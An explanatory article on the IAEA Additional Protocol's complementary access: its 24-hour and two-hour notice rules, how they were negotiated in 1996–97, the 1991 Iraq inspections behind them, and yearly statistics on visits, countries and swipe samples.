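# IAEA complementary access: the 24-hour and two-hour notice periods, how they have worked, and what AI data-centre inspections could take from them

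## Complementary access and its two notice periods

Complementary access is a visit by International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors to places that their ordinary inspections do not cover. The Agency must normally give the state at least 24 hours' notice. When its inspectors are already working on a nuclear site and want to see another part of it, the Agency need give only two hours' notice. Both periods come from the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement that most states have added to their basic agreement with the Agency.

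The IAEA verifies that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, work known as safeguards. Inspectors audit a plant's records, measure its uranium and plutonium, and install seals and cameras to detect whether anything moves between visits. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), every member without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which places all nuclear material in the country under IAEA verification.

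The inspectors' ordinary access, however, depends on what the state reports. INFCIRC/153, the model for these agreements, limits routine inspections to the accounting records and to "strategic points", the agreed spots in each facility where key measurements and surveillance take place. A state could report its reactors accurately, build an undeclared enrichment plant elsewhere and still pass every routine inspection. Iraq built undeclared facilities before the 1991 Gulf War without the IAEA detecting them, and in 1992 the Agency discovered that North Korea had diverted plutonium from a declared reactor. In *Additional Protocol*, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies traces the protocol to these two failures.

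The IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the Agency, approved the model text in 1997 as INFCIRC/540. In addition to its nuclear material, a state that accepts the text must report a map of each nuclear site with a description of every building, its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research that involves no nuclear material, and the factories that make certain specialised equipment. Complementary access allows inspectors to check this additional information in person.

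### How many states accept it

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025. Of these, 144 also had an Additional Protocol: 138 states with comprehensive agreements, the five nuclear-weapon states, and India. Guinea and Somalia have since joined them. On 9 June 2026, Japan told the Board that 140 states had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol (Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, *IAEA6月理事会(議題5(c) 2025年保障措置実施報告(SIR))ステートメント*, 2026). Adding the nuclear-weapon states and India brings the total to 146.

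Not all 146 admit inspectors. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the Russian and Chinese protocols allow no physical access to any facility, and India's has no complementary access provisions. The American protocol excludes activities with direct national security significance. Several states with substantial nuclear programmes have no protocol. As of October 2024, the Center listed Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Syria and Venezuela as not having begun to negotiate one, while Iran had signed one in 2003 but never brought it into force.

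Even when a state has a protocol in force, the IAEA draws its "broader conclusion", the yearly finding that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities, only after a long evaluation. In its response to the IAEA's safeguards report for 2025, the European Union noted that 75 states had received this conclusion and that the evaluation was still under way for 63 others.

### From the decision to the door

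Article 4 of the model protocol governs how visits are arranged. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces the text in full.

Article 4 forbids the Agency to "mechanistically or systematically" verify what the state has declared, so inspectors cannot visit each declared building in turn. In practice, the Agency chooses where to go by analysing the routes by which a particular state could obtain material for a weapon. The IAEA says its staff estimate how long each route would take and set targets for detecting the steps along it. For steps that a state would take in secret, they rely on visits, "particularly complementary access", and on the analysis of information at headquarters.

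The Agency then notifies the state in writing at least 24 hours in advance, giving the reasons for the visit and the activities that the inspectors intend to carry out. If the Agency wants to see "any place on a site" in conjunction with a routine or ad hoc inspection there, or with a visit to check a facility's design, it may ask for a notice period of two hours, or less in "exceptional circumstances", which the protocol does not define. If it does not ask for the shorter period, the 24-hour minimum applies. These minimums protect the state, and the Agency may give longer notice.

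Such short notice periods would be of little use if inspectors had to apply for a visa before each trip. Article 12 therefore requires the state to issue them multiple-entry visas, valid for at least a year, within a month of a request.

Access may take place only during regular working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, so the actual wait can be much longer than the notice period. If the Agency gives 24 hours' notice at 3 p.m. on a Friday, in a country where offices reopen at 9 a.m. on Monday, the period ends on Saturday but the inspectors enter on Monday morning, 66 hours after the notice. Similarly, if the Agency gives two hours' notice at 4 p.m. to a plant whose working day ends at 5 p.m., the visit takes place the next morning. To get the full benefit of short notice, the Agency therefore has to give it early in the day and early in the week.

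If the Agency has a question about a state's declarations or has found an inconsistency in them, it must also give the state an opportunity to clarify the matter before requesting access, unless it considers that delay would prejudice the purpose of the visit. Even then, it may not draw a conclusion until the state has had a chance to explain. A state therefore usually learns which subject concerns the Agency before any notice arrives. As a result, its warning time, meaning all the time it has to hide evidence after the first sign that a visit is likely, can be much longer than the notice period.

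The state may send officials to accompany the inspectors, provided the officials do not delay or impede them. The inspectors need not wait for an official to arrive, so a government that wants to use this right has to keep someone available who can reach the site in time.

### Which places, and for what purpose

Article 5 divides the places open to complementary access into classes. Each class has its own justification under Article 4 and its own list of permitted activities under Article 6.

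| Place | Purpose that justifies access | Minimum notice | What inspectors may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any place on a site (5.a.i) | To assure the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities | 24 hours; two hours or less alongside an inspection or design check on that site | Look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, apply seals |
| Uranium mines and uranium or thorium concentration plants; large stocks of uranium or thorium not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment; material exempt from safeguards; certain nuclear waste (5.a.ii) | The same | 24 hours | Look around, count items, measure and sample material, use radiation detectors, take environmental samples, examine records of the material |
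| Decommissioned facilities and other decommissioned places that once used nuclear material (5.a.iii) | To confirm that the place is still decommissioned | 24 hours | As on a site |
| Places off the sites that do fuel-cycle research without nuclear material, make or import listed equipment, or may have a functional link to a site (5.b) | To resolve a question or inconsistency | 24 hours | Look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, examine production and shipping records |
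| Any other location that the Agency specifies (5.c) | To resolve a question or inconsistency | 24 hours | Take environmental samples; look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples leave the question open |

In the first four classes, inspectors may also use other objective methods that the Board has approved, after consulting the state. In the last class, the state must agree to them.

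The Agency's rights are more limited at places further removed from what the state has declared. On a site, it needs no suspicion and can seek access simply to confirm that nothing is hidden there. At an equipment factory, it needs a question to resolve. At a place missing from the declarations, it also needs a question, and at first it may only take environmental samples, which means swiping surfaces or collecting soil, water or vegetation to find microscopic traces of nuclear material. Inspectors can look around a site as soon as they arrive, but at these undeclared places they can do so only at a later stage, because a laboratory must first analyse the samples to see whether they settle the question.

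The same gradient explains why the two-hour rule cannot cover an undeclared location, a place that the state has not reported as connected with its nuclear activities. The rule applies only to places on a site where inspectors are conducting an inspection or a design check. A site is an area whose boundary the state draws around a nuclear facility when it reports the facility to the Agency. A secret workshop in an industrial suburb has no such boundary, and no inspection is under way there. The Congressional Research Service, in *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, also reads the text as requiring two hours' notice for certain inspections of declared facilities and at least 24 for "any location specified by the Agency" elsewhere. Two-hour access can expose undeclared work inside a declared site, for example in a building that the state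 has described as a warehouse.

A state that cannot give access may sometimes offer a substitute, depending on the class of location. The protocol allows no substitute for sites, mines, declared stocks and decommissioned places. For the research and equipment locations in class 5.b, a state that is "unable" to provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the Agency without delay "through other means". It might produce shipping records or bring the equipment somewhere else for inspectors to examine. For class 5.c, it may also offer adjacent locations where inspectors can take samples. The protocol does not define "unable", so a government that would prefer to keep inspectors out has some room to argue that it qualifies. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, treat the limits on access in Article 5 as part of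 a wider problem of states' constitutional and legal constraints. Article 8 allows a state to invite inspectors to places that the Agency has no right to demand access to.

Inspectors who are given access may still not see everything. Article 7 entitles the state to ask for managed access, which means agreed limits on a visit to protect safety, security or sensitive information, such as commercial secrets or knowledge that would help someone else build a weapon. The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) gives the example of a route through a building that avoids hazardous areas but still lets inspectors understand what the building is for. A state may tell the Agency in advance where it expects to need such limits. Under any arrangement, the inspectors must still be able to provide credible assurance that there is no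 undeclared nuclear material or activity at the location. The time needed to prepare these arrangements matters a great deal when the notice is two hours, as American experience shows.

### Notice for the older kinds of inspection

Inspections under the safeguards agreement have their own notice periods, in paragraphs 83 and 84 of INFCIRC/153, and a state with an Additional Protocol is subject to both sets.

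| Visit | Where inspectors may go | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|
| Design information verification | Facilities whose design the state has reported | One week |
| Ad hoc inspection, to check the state's first report or later changes | Any location where that report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates nuclear material | One week |
| Ad hoc inspection of material entering or leaving the country | The location that the state has notified | 24 hours |
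| Routine inspection of plants and sealed stores with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, over a size threshold | Strategic points and records | 24 hours |
| Routine inspection elsewhere, including reactors | Strategic points and records | One week |
| Unannounced routine inspection | Strategic points and records | None |
| Special inspection | Additional places or information, in agreement with the state | No fixed period; "as promptly as possible" after consultation |
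| Complementary access on a site, alongside an inspection or design check | Any place on that site | Two hours, exceptionally less |
| Other complementary access | The classes in Article 5 | 24 hours |

Routine inspections of the most sensitive plants were thus already subject to a 24-hour notice rule long before negotiators debated the notice period for the new visits in 1996–97. The Agency may also carry out a randomly chosen portion of its routine inspections with no notice. In its guidance, the IAEA acknowledges that states may struggle to arrange escorts for these inspections, but says it may conduct them anyway. Unannounced inspectors can go only to the strategic points, however, where the state has always expected inspections.

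Special inspections have the opposite weakness. They can in principle extend to any location in the country, including one the state has never mentioned, but the Agency must first consult the state and agree on the additional access. If the two disagree, the matter goes to a dispute procedure, or to the Board when action is urgent. A government with something to hide would learn what the Agency suspected and could prolong the discussion. In its guidance, the IAEA describes special inspections as important to its legal authority but acknowledges that it has not often carried them out.

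Complementary access lies between these two. Like a special inspection, it extends beyond the strategic points, and it has a fixed notice period, so a state that keeps inspectors waiting past the deadline has visibly broken a commitment.

### A locked building beside a reactor

A hypothetical case shows how the rules combine. The Agency plans a routine inspection of a power reactor on a Tuesday. Because reactors fall under the one-week rule, it notifies the state by the previous Tuesday, naming the inspectors, the facility and the period of the visit. The inspectors arrive at nine, audit the fuel records and check the seals on the spent-fuel pond. The state's site map describes a locked building across the yard as a store for pump parts.

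The safeguards agreement alone would not give inspectors the right to enter the building on a routine inspection, because it is not a strategic point, but the Additional Protocol gives them access to it as a place on the site. At ten o'clock the Agency gives the state written notice that it seeks access to assure the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities, and that the inspectors will look around, swipe surfaces and use a radiation detector. The state must let them in at noon. The Agency does not have to explain why it chose this building or give the state a chance to answer questions before seeking access.

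The operator may object that the building also houses a supplier's confidential prototype, which is a ground for managed access. The state could cover the prototype and lead the inspectors around it, provided they can still establish what the building is for. The inspectors may take swipe samples from the benches and the floor. They have no automatic right to read the files in the office, because Article 6 lists the examination of records for mines, declared stocks and equipment factories but not for places on a site.

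The state has more warning than the two-hour figure suggests. It had known for a week that inspectors would be on the site that Tuesday and could ask to see any building there, though not which one they would choose. A cautious operator with something to conceal would have removed it over the weekend. To eliminate that week of warning, the Agency would have to attach its request to an unannounced inspection. The protocol permits this because an unannounced inspection is still a routine one.

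If the same building stood fifty metres away, outside the site boundary, the two-hour rule would not apply, even though inspectors could see it just as well from the yard. If the state has not declared the building, the Agency can ask what goes on there, on the ground that it might have a functional link to the reactor. The Agency can request access only if the reply leaves a question or inconsistency, normally after giving the state a chance to resolve it, and must then give 24 hours' notice. The state may reply that it is unable to open the building and offer an alternative. The occupants will therefore know of the Agency's interest from its first enquiry, before any inspector enters.

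## The negotiation of 1996–97: why 24 hours and two hours

The IAEA's right to open a locked building on a nuclear site grew out of what its inspectors found in Iraq in 1991. Before the Gulf War they had visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre, Al Tuwaitha, twice a year to check two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage facility. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, estimates that these places covered little more than a quarter of the site.

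After the war, the UN Security Council sent the inspectors back with far wider powers, and they learned what had gone on in the other buildings. According to the first volume of the *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), Iraqi scientists had secretly separated plutonium there, converted uranium into the compounds needed for enrichment, tested enrichment equipment and worked on a neutron initiator, the component that starts the chain reaction in a bomb. Demetrius Perricos, who led the first team, called the buildings "a whole, new area of Tuwaitha" that safeguards inspectors had never entered (quoted in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Activities*, 2002).

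Shorter notice would not have helped the inspectors at Tuwaitha. They already visited the site twice a year, but Iraq's safeguards agreement gave them no routine right to enter neighbouring buildings. A right to enter every building would have made secret work there much riskier, but it would not have exposed the whole programme. Tuwaitha housed mainly laboratory-scale activities, and Iraq put its production plants at sites it never declared, such as Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat. At least one government suspected Tarmiya before the war, but Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the Agency could have followed up a tip, since it would have needed much stronger evidence to justify a special inspection.

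### Two army bases in June 1991

Advance notice became important once Iraq started moving evidence. Resolution 687, which set the ceasefire terms, allowed inspectors to visit any site, declared or not. When the first team left in May, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up disc-shaped objects they had buried outside Tuwaitha. These were magnets for electromagnetic enrichment, a method that separates uranium isotopes by sending a beam of charged atoms through a magnetic field.

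A second team followed the magnets to an army barracks at Abu Gharaib. According to a photograph caption in the United Nations' *Field Coverage*, the Iraqis turned the team away on 23 and 25 June and let it in on 26 June, after the equipment had gone. The Security Council met that evening. According to its *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Meeting* (1991), the American representative said that work crews had been "frantically removing the equipment" while officials barred the inspectors, who at one point had to stand aside to let heavy moving equipment into the base. The French representative complained of four lost days, in which Iraq could have eliminated traces of forbidden work, and said the mission could succeed only with access at any time and in any place.

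On 28 June the team arrived at another military camp, at Falluja, without telling the Iraqis where it was going. The guards again refused to let it in. During the argument, two inspectors climbed a nearby water tower and saw a convoy leaving through a rear exit, several miles away. Two others drove after it and found and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment. In Thorne's account, the Iraqis had left in such a hurry that some of the loads were uncovered and several vehicles had stalled. *U.N. to Send Special Mission to Baghdad* (1991), a news report of the same day, also mentions the photographs, citing Rolf Ekeus, the head of the UN commission on Iraq's weapons. The UN Security Council (1991) demanded "immediate and unimpeded access" to the objects and sent a high-level mission to Baghdad. On 7 July Iraq declared its enrichment programme.

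Iraq refused entry at both bases, so the inspectors' legal right to enter did not decide either outcome. At Abu Gharaib, Iraq used the three days between the first refusal and the inspection to empty the site. At Falluja, it had no time to prepare, and the inspectors obtained their evidence without getting through the gate.

The inspectors had other advantages besides surprise. Foreign intelligence had led them to the magnets, and they could see the back of the camp. The equipment was also so heavy that moving it took a convoy, whereas a few boxes of documents could have left in the boot of a car. Finally, the inspectors had the backing of a binding resolution and economic sanctions, which inspectors on an ordinary safeguards visit lack.

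### How "no notice" entered the draft

Iraq was only one origin of the protocol. Laura Rockwood, the Agency's negotiator in the talks, points out in *Model Additional Protocol* that the idea predated the discovery of the Iraqi programme, where most accounts begin. North Korea then showed how slow the existing procedure could be. In 1993 the Agency's Director General, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection of two suspected stores of radioactive waste. North Korea refused. The Board gave it three months to comply, but it refused again and threatened to leave the NPT.

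In November 1993 the Agency's Secretariat, its permanent staff, set up Programme 93+2 to work out how to detect undeclared activities. Surprise inspections were among the measures it studied. In a later article published by the IAEA (2003), Richard Hooper, who managed the programme, listed short-notice access to all buildings on a site as one of the things the Agency needed to detect such activities. Some governments had been uneasy about the direction of reform before the programme began. Germany worried that the Agency would look like an "international police force", and India feared "police on the prowl".

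The Secretariat was most ambitious in February 1995, when it told the Board that no-notice inspections would be valuable at any building on a nuclear site, at other declared places and even at undeclared ones. Its later draft protocol dropped most of this. The draft required no notice for places on a site where inspectors were already carrying out an inspection or a design check, and at least 24 hours' notice for all other visits.

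The 24-hour period came from the Secretariat and matched the existing rule for routine inspections of the most sensitive plants. Several governments later tried to lengthen it, but most of the argument was about inspectors who were already on site.

### Locked doors, private owners and escorts

At the Board's meeting in June 1996, Italy, speaking for the European Union, asked for 24 hours' notice of every complementary access visit. The United States wanted the Board to adopt the Secretariat's draft as it stood. After twelve hours of debate over two days, the Board instead gave the draft to a committee open to all member states. It became known as Committee 24 because it was the 24th committee the Board had created.

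When the committee first met, in July, Japan said that 24 hours' notice should be the rule in principle, to reduce the practical difficulties for states while keeping the visits effective. Belgium considered at least 24 hours essential in all cases, to avoid confusion. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, many of these requests arose from a practical problem. A building with no nuclear material in it may be closed even to the officials who escort the inspectors around the rest of the site, so someone has to find the person with the key.

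The Secretariat replied that it would be unreasonable to make an inspector wait 24 hours if he was in a control room with a local representative and asked to see what was behind a door. But the state might reasonably want some notice if he asked to see an adjacent building that was not in daily use and could not be opened immediately. The second example conceded part of Japan's point, since the draft gave the state no notice in either case.

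After the July meetings, Japan, Belgium, Egypt and Germany proposed in writing at least 24 hours' notice everywhere. Argentina commented that gaining access to private property might take longer. American lawyers later had to work through this difficulty in detail. Slovakia suggested replacing "No notice" with "Short notice".

States' positions moved further apart in October. Algeria asked for at least 36 hours for all locations, and Egypt and Syria for at least 48. Rosenthal and colleagues note that these states' wording would have ruled out even the unannounced routine inspections that their existing safeguards agreements allowed. New Zealand, the United States, Finland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria opposed a 24-hour rule for inspectors already on a site. The Netherlands would accept short notice if inspectors could stay on the premises while they waited.

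Two proposals in October pointed towards a compromise. Japan, with American support, suggested 24 hours' notice in normal cases and a shorter period only in very exceptional ones. Australia suggested 24 hours' notice on sites too, unless the Agency believed that this would undermine the purpose of the visit, in which case the state would have to grant access within two hours. The Secretariat then explained that it had always used "no notice" to mean short notice, and that it had successfully used a maximum of two hours in field trials.

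The committee's chairman included all the main variants in square brackets in his Draft 4 and left the choice to the meetings in January 1997.

### The compromise of January 1997

The previous summer, Germany had asked for 24 hours' notice everywhere. In January it opened the discussion with the text that became the basis of the rule. The Agency would give at least 24 hours' notice, but for places on a site where it was already at work, the period would shrink to two hours or less "if the Agency so requests". The notice would be in writing and would give the Agency's reasons and planned activities. The United Kingdom wanted to be sure that a state could not use this requirement to delay access beyond the notice period.

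Most speakers, including Belgium, supported the German text, but several wanted a firmer lower limit. The Netherlands doubted that a state could always find escorts within two hours. Australia thought anything shorter would cause problems for some states and proposed "not less than two hours". Eight delegations endorsed the text with this amendment. The United States argued that two hours was nothing new, because in practice the Agency already gave about that much notice of its "unannounced" inspections.

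Algeria and Saudi Arabia still preferred 24 hours on sites. Brazil did not think 24 hours was enough, and Chile had the same concern about places outside the state's direct authority, where officials might be unable to arrange access in a day. The Secretariat promised to apply the rules flexibly and to accept a state's "best efforts" where obstacles arose, but insisted that it needed the authority to act promptly when necessary.

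| Text | Notice on a site, alongside an inspection or design check | Notice elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat's first three drafts, 1995–96 | None | At least 24 hours |
| Chairman's Draft 4, October 1996 | Three options: up to two hours; 24 hours; or 24 hours unless this would prejudice the visit, and then access within two hours | At least 24, 36 or 48 hours |
| German proposal, January 1997 | Two hours or even less, if the Agency requests it | At least 24 hours |
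| Chairman's Draft 5, January 1997 | Not less than two hours, if the Agency requests it; none in exceptional circumstances | At least 24 hours |
| Chairman's Draft 6, February 1997 | At least two hours, if the Agency requests it; less in exceptional circumstances | At least 24 hours |

In the Australian proposal of October and the first option of Draft 4, two hours was the longest that a state could keep inspectors waiting, but in Drafts 5 and 6 it became the shortest notice that the Agency could normally give. States that wanted time to find keys and escorts had turned the Secretariat's maximum into a guaranteed minimum. In return, the Agency could choose the short period whenever it was already on a site, without having to show that 24 hours' notice would do harm.

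### The field trials

In January the Secretariat also told the committee that when inspectors already on a site during its field trials asked for very short-notice access to other places there, they were inside within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, no delegation questioned this figure.

The figure was good evidence against the practical objections. Japan and Belgium had argued that a state needed a day to organise access, but the trials showed that operators could usually find the key and an escort in a quarter of an hour, which made two hours seem generous. Still, the trials covered only 35 cases. Even in a random sample of that size, one failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 15 per cent, and this sample was not random because governments had volunteered to take part.

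The trials relied on volunteers, who had no reason to stall, so they measured how quickly a cooperative operator can give access. The Agency most needs short notice when an operator would rather keep inspectors out, as Iraq did for three days at Abu Gharaib. The trials also did not test whether 15 minutes, or two hours, is too little time to hide anything, which depends on what is in the building and how easily someone can carry it away. All 35 cases concerned places on nuclear sites, so they offered no evidence about access to private property, which worried Argentina, or to places outside the state's direct authority, which worried Chile.

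### "Exceptional circumstances"

Draft 5 would have let the Agency give no advance notice in "exceptional circumstances", and the last round of debate was mainly about what that phrase meant. Japan accepted it on the understanding that it covered situations such as "hot pursuit", or "a clear and present danger" of the kind that had existed in Iraq. Japan also proposed new wording, under which the notice "may be less than two hours" instead of being waived. South Korea supported the change and wanted a very strict interpretation.

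The Secretariat said it could not define the phrase exhaustively. It accepted Japan's wording and broadly shared Japan's understanding, but found "hot pursuit" too dramatic. It also wanted to cover the more ordinary case of an inspector on a site who sees something they don't understand and asks for an explanation and access.

The committee did not choose between these two readings, which differ widely. If inspectors watched workers loading crates onto a lorry behind a building they had just asked about, both readings would justify immediate access. If an inspector only noticed an unexplained ventilation duct on the roof of a supposed warehouse, the Secretariat's reading could justify it, but Japan's probably would not.

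Syria and Saudi Arabia made a last attempt to lengthen the notice period, to 48 or even 72 hours. They argued that countries had different procedures for admitting inspectors and their equipment, and that the extra time would prevent problems on arrival. The chairman refused to reopen the 24-hour period because of the notice periods that states had already accepted in their safeguards agreements. He adopted Japan's wording in Draft 6, which the committee and then the Board accepted without further comment on the article.

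Rosenthal and colleagues conclude from the text and the record that the Agency alone decides when circumstances are exceptional. A state may disagree, but the protocol does not require its consent for the shorter notice. Even in an emergency, the Agency must give written notice with its reasons before inspectors can expect access, and its authority to call the circumstances exceptional does not get them inside if they are refused entry.

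The negotiators also left open how far a state can rely on the Secretariat's remark about "best efforts". The article on notice makes no exception for best efforts, but a government that missed the two-hour deadline because it could not find an escort might well cite the remark in its defence.

The negotiators also did not discuss what happens when inspectors arrive for an unannounced routine inspection and ask to see another building on the site. Rosenthal and colleagues assume the two-hour rule would apply, as its wording suggests, but no delegation confirmed this during the negotiation.

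## How often the IAEA uses complementary access, and where

The negotiators of 1997 had 35 test cases to draw on. Twenty years later, the IAEA was making well over a hundred complementary access visits a year. In 2019 it made 149, along with 2,179 inspections and 625 design checks, so complementary access accounted for about one in twenty field activities.

These figures come from the IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020). The Agency circulates its yearly implementation reports only to governments, but copies of several have appeared on Arms Control Law, a legal blog. The reports include details missing from the Agency's public summaries, such as tables of activities in each country.

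### The yearly totals

The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Reports* for 2014 (2015), 2015 (2016), 2018 (2019) and 2019 each give totals for their own year and the year before. Together they cover 2013 to 2015 and 2017 to 2019, but not 2016.

| Calendar year | Visits | States visited | Share of all field activities | Days in the field | Swipe samples | Statements on questions or inconsistencies |
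|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 71 | 24 | 2.7% | 124 | 36 | 6 |
| 2014 | 78 | 23 | 2.8% | 143.5 | 54 | 4 |
| 2015 | 64 | 20 | 2.3% | 135 | 43 | 23 |
| 2017 | 140 | 42 | 4.9% | 264 | 158 | 17 |
| 2018 | 183 | 51 | 6.1% | 329.5 | 150 | 24 |
| 2019 | 149 | 35 | 5.0% | 282 | 175 | 18 |

The shares are the visits divided by the total of visits, inspections and design checks. The days add up all inspectors' time, including travel and rest. In the statements in the last column, the Agency tells a state what it has found about a question or inconsistency. The visits include a few in Taiwan, which the Agency lists separately from the states.

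The figures for later years are less detailed. The IAEA counted 140 visits from July 2021 to June 2022, a figure left out of the table because it spans two calendar years. For 2024, the IAEA reported more than 3,000 field verification activities of all kinds, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. The total was also about 3,000 in 2018 and 2019. If complementary access still made up 5 or 6 per cent of the total, there would have been 150 to 180 visits in 2024, but this is an extrapolation.

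The number of visits roughly doubled between 2015 and 2017. Part of the increase came from Iran, which began applying the Additional Protocol provisionally in January 2016 and received 41 visits in 2018. But even without Iran there were 142 visits in 2018, more than twice the total for 2015. New protocols cannot explain much of the growth, because the number of states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol rose only from 121 to 129.

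Most of the growth came from visiting more countries. The number of countries visited more than doubled between 2014 and 2018, while the average number of visits to each rose only from about 3.4 to 3.6. Belgium, Bulgaria, Chile, Cuba and Finland, for example, had no visits in 2014 and at least one each in 2018.

The IAEA has explained only in general terms why the number of visits varies. In its reports for 2014 and 2015, it wrote that the number fluctuated with its "need to clarify its knowledge on States". By 2018 it was citing its "verification needs" instead. Neither phrase sets a target, and a state cannot infer from one year's total how many visits to expect in the next.

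Iran also complicates comparisons with later years. It stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, so the 140 visits of 2021–22 all took place elsewhere. Excluding Iran, the Agency made 142 visits in 2018 and 116 in 2019, which suggests that it did not later cut back on visits to other countries.

### Which countries

The visits are very unevenly distributed. Iran, Japan and Canada together received 46 per cent of them in 2019.

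| Country | Visits in 2018 | Visits in 2019 | Inspections in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 41 | 33 | 432 |
| Japan | 24 | 24 | 279 |
| Canada | 10 | 12 | 246 |
| South Korea | 9 | 7 | 59 |
| Ukraine | 10 | 7 | 39 |
| Kazakhstan | 7 | 6 | 11 |
| Taiwan | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| Germany | 7 | 5 | 168 |
| South Africa | 6 | 4 | 49 |
| Five nuclear-weapon states together | 2 | 0 | 79 |
| All countries | 183 | 149 | 2,179 |

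Iran probably ranks first because inspectors were there so often, rather than because it was under more suspicion. In 2019 they were in Iran constantly to monitor the 2015 nuclear deal, and carried out a fifth of all their inspections there. Iran's share of complementary access was about the same. It received roughly eight complementary access visits for every hundred inspections, while Japan, whose programme caused no comparable alarm, received nearly nine.

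In other countries, the number of complementary access visits did not track the number of inspections. Kazakhstan had six visits and eleven inspections, while Germany had five visits and 168 inspections. Kazakhstan is the world's largest uranium producer and has many places of interest outside its reactors and fuel plants, which may account for some of the difference. The Agency was evidently not adding a fixed number of visits to each inspection schedule, which would have been hard to reconcile with the protocol's ban on "mechanistic" verification.

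In 2019, the IAEA made no complementary access visits to 96 of the 131 states that had both agreements, counting Iran. Seventy-eight of those states had none in either 2018 or 2019. Most of the 78 have little or no nuclear industry, but they include Armenia and Slovakia, which run nuclear power plants. Inspectors went to those two countries several times a year without using complementary access.

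A country can therefore receive the broader conclusion without a complementary access visit in the year it covers. The Agency says only that it must have performed complementary access "as necessary" beforehand. It drew the conclusion for 69 states in 2019. Of these, 42 had no visit that year, and 31 of those 42 had none in 2018 either. This is easy to defend for states such as Monaco and the Holy See, but for a state with reactors and laboratories, the finding in such a year rests on earlier visits, ordinary inspections and analysis at headquarters.

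Of the five nuclear-weapon states, only France received visits in these two years, and both of its visits were in 2018. The Agency has no reason to look for secret weapons programmes in these states, because they are already known to have nuclear weapons. It says it applies protocols there partly to collect and verify information that could improve its conclusions about other countries. For instance, a French export record might show whether a customer had declared everything it bought.

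### What kinds of place, and at how much notice

The Agency does not divide the visits in these yearly tables by notice period or kind of location, so readers cannot tell from them how many of the 149 visits in 2019 followed two hours' notice, or how many were to reactor sites, mines or factories. The tables do contain some indirect evidence.

In 2019 the Agency made three visits in Kyrgyzstan, two in Namibia and one in Cuba, but did no inspections or design checks there. The two-hour rule applies only to visits made alongside such work, so all six must have come under the 24-hour rule. In 2018 the same was true of 11 visits in ten countries, including Croatia, Denmark, Mongolia and Viet Nam. These are minimum figures, since visits in other countries could also have come under the 24-hour rule.

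The six visits in 2019 took 40 days of inspectors' time in the field, or nearly seven days each, mostly because inspectors had to travel there for that purpose alone. The other 143 visits took 242 days, or 1.7 days each. That is equivalent to two inspectors spending less than a day on each visit, which leaves almost no time for international travel. Inspectors probably made most of these visits during trips they were already making, or from one of the Agency's regional offices.

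Inspectors must already be in the country to give two-hour notice, but that alone is not enough. An inspector who finishes work at a reactor on Tuesday and drives to a factory on Wednesday still has to give 24 hours' notice. Even at the reactor, the Agency can choose the longer period. The published figures are therefore consistent with either a large majority of two-hour visits or a much smaller number.

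Kyrgyzstan and Namibia had no nuclear facilities under safeguards in 2019, and no other places where the Agency was accounting for nuclear material, so the five visits there cannot have been to buildings on an ordinary nuclear site. Inspectors most likely went to mines and concentration plants, since Namibia is a major uranium producer and Kyrgyzstan has a history of uranium mining and processing.

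These visits were few, but they were valuable because the Additional Protocol gave inspectors access to countries where the basic safeguards agreement let them do very little. Both countries had small quantities protocols, agreements that suspend most ordinary safeguards in states with very little nuclear material. Theirs followed the original text, which even suspends the IAEA's right to carry out ad hoc and special inspections.

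Fukushima Daiichi in Japan is at the opposite extreme. Three reactors there are so badly damaged that inspectors cannot reach the fuel inside to verify it, so the Agency watches the site with cameras and radiation detectors, supplemented by what it calls "frequent short-notice inspections and complementary access". The 2019 report describes such a routine at no other site, and some of Japan's 24 visits must have taken place there. The visits there are meant to ensure that nobody removes fuel from the wreckage unnoticed, which is a more limited task than looking for a secret programme.

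In 2019 there were 18 statements on questions and inconsistencies, and 149 visits. The low number of statements suggests that most visits were to sites, mines and decommissioned buildings, which the Agency can enter without first raising a question. The comparison is only a rough guide to how many visits arose from a specific doubt, because one statement might cover several visits, and correspondence might settle a question without a visit. The European Commission, which has its own nuclear laboratories, accounted for one visit in 2019.

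Visits to undeclared locations are probably the rarest. In the best-known cases, beginning in 2019, the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three such locations in Iran.

### What inspectors bring back

During complementary access in 2019, inspectors took 175 swipe samples in 28 of the 35 states they visited, and 14 samples of other kinds in four states. The Agency lists another 230 swipes from inspections and design checks. Complementary access made up 5 per cent of field activity but produced 43 per cent of the swipes, up from about 10 per cent in 2013.

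This shift fits the different purposes of the visits. Inspectors checking fuel rods against an accounting record mainly need to count and measure them. In a supposed warehouse, they may see only shelves, but swiping the shelves with a cloth can pick up particles from work that stopped long ago. The Agency does not publish how many of the samples contained something unexpected, so the number of swipes does not show how productive the visits were.

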